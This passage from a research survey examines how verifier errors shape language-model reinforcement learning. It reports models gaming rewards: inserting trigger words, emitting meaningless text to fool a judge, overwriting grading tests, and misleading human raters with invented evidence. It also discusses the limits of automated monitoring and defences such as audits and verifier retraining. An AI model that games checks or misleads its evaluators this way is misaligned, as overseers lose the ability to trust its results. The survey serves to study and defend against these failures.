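The opposite policy, optimism, raises the reward of uncertain answers so that the model tries them and people can label the results. In the Gaussian case, Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic reward of μ + σ²/(2β), which gives A 0.71 and B 0.96 at β = 0.5.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a version that repeats four steps:

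1. Sample one response from the current model and one from the previous model.
2. Ask which response is better.
3. Refit the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
4. Add a bonus for uncertainty to the new rewards, and update the language model.

The total shortfall from the best possible model provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, if the true reward is among those the reward model can represent. The bonus takes a lot of computation, and simpler bonuses don't always work. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) explains how bonuses can fail and sets out a condition that a bonus must meet to move a model towards uncertain responses.

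The case for optimism depends on whether the verifier can learn from the answers that optimism encourages. If people label B as good, the reward model's mean for B might stay at 0.8 while its standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, B's pessimistic reward is then 0.75, above A's 0.65. If people label B as bad, its mean falls and the model stops giving it. If the reward model is fixed, no new labels correct the bonus, so optimism trains the model towards the answers whose reward estimates are most uncertain.

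Pessimism is therefore the safer choice when the preference data are fixed, or when answers go straight to users and mistakes could do serious harm. Optimism makes sense while developers are still collecting labels and bad answers do little harm. A developer can use both, by exploring optimistically to gather labels and then training the final model pessimistically on them. The same measurement can also serve both purposes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar answers using a signal that earlier research used to reward unfamiliar behaviour.

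Optimism also requires raters who can judge unfamiliar answers. If they can't tell whether an unusual research plan is sound, asking them may add little information, and the reward model should remain uncertain about the plan.

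## Errors the verifier confidently accepts

A penalty on uncertainty protects only against errors that the verifier is uncertain about. A hidden error is a wrong output that the verifier gives a high score with low estimated uncertainty, so neither number distinguishes it from a right answer. The penalty can even favour a hidden error over a right answer. Suppose a reward model gives a right answer and a hidden error the same mean of 0.8, but standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.05 respectively. At β = 0.1, the pessimistic reward is 0.35 for the right answer and 0.79 for the hidden error.

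Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are correct, 5% are errors the verifier accepts, and the other 75% are errors it rejects. If training removes the rejected outputs and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, which is a large improvement. But the share of outputs that are accepted errors also rises, from 5% to 20%. The reported success rate is then 100%, and there are no rejected outputs left that might prompt someone to look for the remaining errors.

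This assumes that the accepted outputs keep their ratios, and ordinary updates favour whichever accepted output is likelier. Suppose the correct outputs divide evenly between ten solutions, at 2% each, while the hidden errors all make the same mistake. At 5%, the mistake is then the likeliest accepted output. If the rejected outputs also share one answer, the simplified softmax model without a KL penalty goes through these stages:

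| Verifier accepts | Correct | Hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (before training) | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 64% | 26% |
| 99% | 58% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 38% | 62% |

Accuracy rises at first, then falls while the verifier's acceptance rate is still rising slowly. In a real language model, correct solutions share steps and wording, so reinforcing one helps the others, which should make this outcome less likely.

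### Random errors and Youden's J

A verifier error is random if it depends only on whether the output is correct, as when a verifier reverses one verdict in ten by chance. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the question or output, such as a keyword or the size of the answer. A model can learn to trigger only systematic errors, for example by producing the keyword.

For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on Youden's J. This is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. (It is unrelated to the J that stood for the acceptance probability earlier.) The argument has three steps:

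1. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward of a right answer is the share of right answers accepted, and likewise for wrong answers. The difference between the two averages is J.
2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ.
3. A right answer's average advantage therefore exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ. If J is positive, right answers become more likely. If J is negative, wrong ones do.

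J is the rate at which a verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so it can be positive even when most accepted answers are wrong. Suppose 20% of answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. It accepts more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones, but J is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so training should still raise accuracy.

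Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and reversing some of the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of new problems on one try. After two passes through the training problems, the results were:

| J | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
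| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction well. Rad and colleagues also argue that when J is positive, noise slows training without changing where it ends. The experiment is compatible with this but was too short to confirm it, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

At the same J, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts that rejecting right answers does more harm. The gap of J/σ explains the result better. On a question that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 when all the errors are rejections and 0.44 when they are all acceptances, so the verifier that wrongly rejects gives a signal about 2.3 times as strong.

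Even when errors are random, J doesn't fully predict the results of training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards of 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

J changes during training when the verifier's errors are systematic. In the opening example, the verifier accepts every right answer and 5 of every 80 wrong ones, so J starts at 0.94. Once training has removed the rejected outputs, the verifier accepts every wrong answer the model still gives, so J is zero. A verifier can therefore have a high J before training and still be unable to tell the trained model's right answers from its wrong ones.

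### Errors planted in an arithmetic task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect verifier. The models worked out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Olmo 3 7B for 500 steps, with new questions at every step and four answers per question.

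Some of the planted errors rejected right answers, for example those containing a common formatting mark. Others accepted wrong answers, either because they were close to the right number or because the response contained a particular word. The researchers then tested the trained models on 500 new sums, with these results in per cent:

| Planted error | Qwen3, one try | Qwen3, pass@16 | Olmo 3, one try | Olmo 3, pass@16 |
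|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| None | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting mark | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
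| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three kinds. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends at a similar level. Random errors and systematic rejections caused delays, though Olmo 3 was still more than 13 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off below what a perfect verifier would have produced. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero.

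Training with approximate answers plateaued because the models soon learned to get close to the correct answer. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer. Almost all outputs then earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. Olmo 3 missed out on accuracy and also lost coverage, ending with a lower pass@16 than its base model.

The two keywords had different effects because the models learned a whole style of response along with each word. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually did the sum properly. The models could not run code, so responses that mentioned "python" contained a short program and an invented result, and rewarding them taught the models to stop doing arithmetic.

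Systematic rejections did much less harm, even when they were extreme. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and Olmo 3 learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the result

Egashira and colleagues show most directly that a verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. They halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the result of training was worse, especially for Olmo 3. This is because a one-sided range rewards the model for aiming to that side of the right answer, whereas a range on both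 sides still rewards aiming at the right answer itself.

To find out what does predict the result, they trained Olmo 3 separately with 51 different three-word phrases as the trigger for acceptance. For each phrase they calculated the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those responses are right more often than others. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

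| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompanied right answers led to plateaus. Phrases that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start, but did almost no harm if they were rare. With "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

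The faulty verifier rewarded the rare, unhelpful phrases every time, yet they died out. Egashira and colleagues say this happened because true correctness didn't reinforce them, but it was probably because the model learned the arithmetic before it had produced the phrases often enough to learn them. Once most answers were right, the phrases earned little extra reward.

The same verifier error can be harmless to one model and ruin another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole that depended on that word had no effect on it. But most of the verifiers that accepted approximate answers made it collapse, whereas the base models only plateaued.

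Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Their evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### When accepted errors take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors gain on correct answers. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of errors among accepted outputs. For the correct outputs, the accepted errors and the rejected outputs, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change to the model's weights raises each group's log-probability fastest. Under idealised training with exact gradients, q grows when

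(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term can be positive or negative, and is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and reflects the errors' contribution to the updates, which grows with their share.

In the softmax model with one correct answer and one accepted error, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the error gains only if it makes up more than half of the accepted outputs. With ten equally likely correct solutions, the terms become −0.1 and 1.1q, and the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The errors in the opening example started above this threshold, at 20%, so they took over.

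In a simulation, Moya and colleagues also found that the effect on accuracy depended on what share of accepted outputs were errors at the start. When the share was 10%, accuracy rose along with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Two worlds could have the same verifier and model, with every accepted answer right in one and some wrong in the other. The prompts, outputs, rewards and weight updates would be the same in both, so a monitor would raise an alarm in both or in neither. The verifier's stated confidence doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both.

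The proof assumes that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond what the verifier reports. An engineer who reads a few accepted outputs and finds gibberish has learned something the verifier didn't report. The theorem therefore rules out detecting these errors by automatically monitoring the reward curves, but someone who can judge the work may still detect them.

In one test, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the error easy to find and taught it to the model beforehand, so the result shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't measure how common it is.

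### Judges, tests and lucky answers

Training a model against a verifier can expose weaknesses that tests on fixed data miss. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small judge model to recognise right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. On a fixed set of answers the checker had rejected, the judge accepted 62% of the right ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%.

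They then used the fine-tuned judge alongside the rule-based checker to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while the true success rate, as estimated by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6% on six benchmarks. Training with the rule-based checker alone gave 55.0%, and adding the judge without fine-tuning gave 57.3%.

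The judge without fine-tuning was also vulnerable. In a separate test, empty symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover this exploit. A verifier that outputs a verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning, was much harder to fool. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o estimate throughout training. This may be because it writes no reasoning for a misleading answer to steer.

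Unit tests that pass wrong code don't always cause this kind of failure. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run on the original MBPP tests, in which wrong code that passed the tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20 points, and the share of accepted errors didn't grow over 800 steps. The model didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests, perhaps because each test suite had different ones.

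A loophole that works on every problem is more dangerous. In another study they cite, models could overwrite the tests that graded them. Researchers first trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which overwrote the tests. Two of the models began doing this within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four did it rarely or not at all.

Accepting a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning is an error if the developer wants valid reasoning, but not if only the answer matters. A verifier that checks only the answer accepts such solutions, including lucky guesses, with complete confidence either way. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) criticises methods that label every step of a solution as correct because the final answer is.

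Process reward models, which score each reasoning step, are meant to solve this problem, but they can reward reasoning that only looks good. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained against such a verifier lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers merely rephrased its responses.

### People persuaded by wrong answers

The best-known evidence that human verifiers can fail comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

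After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the share that were correct barely changed. In one version of the passage task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Their stated confidence in wrong answers also rose, though the payment scheme discouraged them from saying they were unsure. The models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

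Later work has seriously weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, the effect didn't appear. They don't dispute that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The other experiments remain uncorrected, so the original figures are not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

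*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results show that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but they don't measure how many people came to believe something false.

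### How narrowing hides errors

People often look for errors by sampling a model several times and checking whether its answers agree, but this misses errors that the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the right answer to a question half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half, five samples will disagree 94% of the time, so the user can see there is a problem. If the verifier accepts both answers and training raises the wrong one's frequency to 98%, five samples will disagree only about 10% of the time, and a majority vote will almost always pick the wrong answer. If training also uses the majority answer as the label for its reward, it will then reward the wrong answer.

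A narrower model thus appears more reliable whether it has settled on a right answer or a wrong one. Drawing more samples from it does little to expose an error, but comparing its answers with those of a different model, or of its own base model, may help. In this example, the base model would give the right answer half the time. The comparison only shows that the two models disagree, so someone still has to find out which is right.

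### Fresh audits

The most direct remedy is for a person, or a checker more reliable than the verifier, to review a random sample of accepted outputs. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. These samples are small enough for a developer to repeat the review throughout training, which matters because the errors change and because verifiers tend to catch fewer of the mistakes that stronger models make.

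Audits can also correct the training. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues added an update that made the errors found in audits less likely. They removed any part of this update that would have slowed the rise in acceptance, so the probability taken from errors went to correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. The task had a single loophole, so a few audits were enough to reveal it, but a verifier with many unrelated gaps would need more audits.

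Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct arithmetic.

The auditor must also be hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against a judge that reasons before giving a verdict also learned to fool the separate judge that the researchers used to measure true quality.

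### Varied verifiers

If three verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of wrong answers pass all three. But errors that the verifiers share still get through, as happens with ensembles of reward models.

Combining verifiers works well for choosing between finished answers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined reward models and judges to select from many answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to more accurate verifiers. It estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree, so it needs very few labelled answers. Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy, well above majority voting and a plain average of the verifiers' scores.

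Weaver's estimates assume that verifiers err independently of one another, both on right answers and on wrong ones. But judges often share errors. In one case, nine judges counted for only about two independent votes. If several verifiers share a mistake, their agreement makes them look accurate, and Weaver may give them more weight. Weaver also uses a fixed generator that has not learned to exploit the verifiers, so its results don't show that a model could safely train against the same combination of verifiers. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested methods for combining correlated judges during reinforcement learning.

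### Updating the verifier

Developers can also retrain the verifier on the errors it accepts. Juneja and colleagues automate the search for such errors with two models. One introduces an error into a correct step of a mathematical solution, and is rewarded if the verifier still accepts the step. The other, the verifier, is rewarded for each correct verdict. Half of its training data is correct steps and half is altered ones, including some from earlier versions of the first model so that the verifier still catches the errors it learned to detect before.

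Models were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average when they chose their steps with the resulting verifier than with the best earlier method. Like Weaver, the verifier helped select outputs from models that weren't being trained against it. The labels come from a program that compares each altered step with a reference solution, so the verifier can also learn that program's mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi cite a reinforcement learning test in which researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. The average number of accepted errors during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search found other strings that fooled the improved judge 9 to 31% of the time. Updating a verifier closes only known loopholes, so developers have to keep looking for new ones as the model improves.

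### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether a proof is valid. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained on their own majority answers, with Lean as an extra check, did about as well as models trained on the correct answers. One model averaged 35.40% with the first method and 35.56% with the second.

Lean can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a developer wants a theorem about every number above 3 and below 5, but reverses the signs and writes "below 3 and above 5". No number meets that condition, so any claim about all such numbers is true and has a valid proof. Lean correctly accepts the proof, and the model earns a reward without proving the intended theorem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five collections of formal problems, including empty statements like this one and statements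 that are impossible to prove. In the study that added Lean to majority answers, the system first translated each answer into a formal statement, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

This risk depends on how many statements there are and who reads them. Mathematicians can study the formal statement of one famous conjecture until they are sure it means what they intended. A developer who trains a model on many thousands of machine-translated statements can't do that for each one, and has to audit a sample instead.
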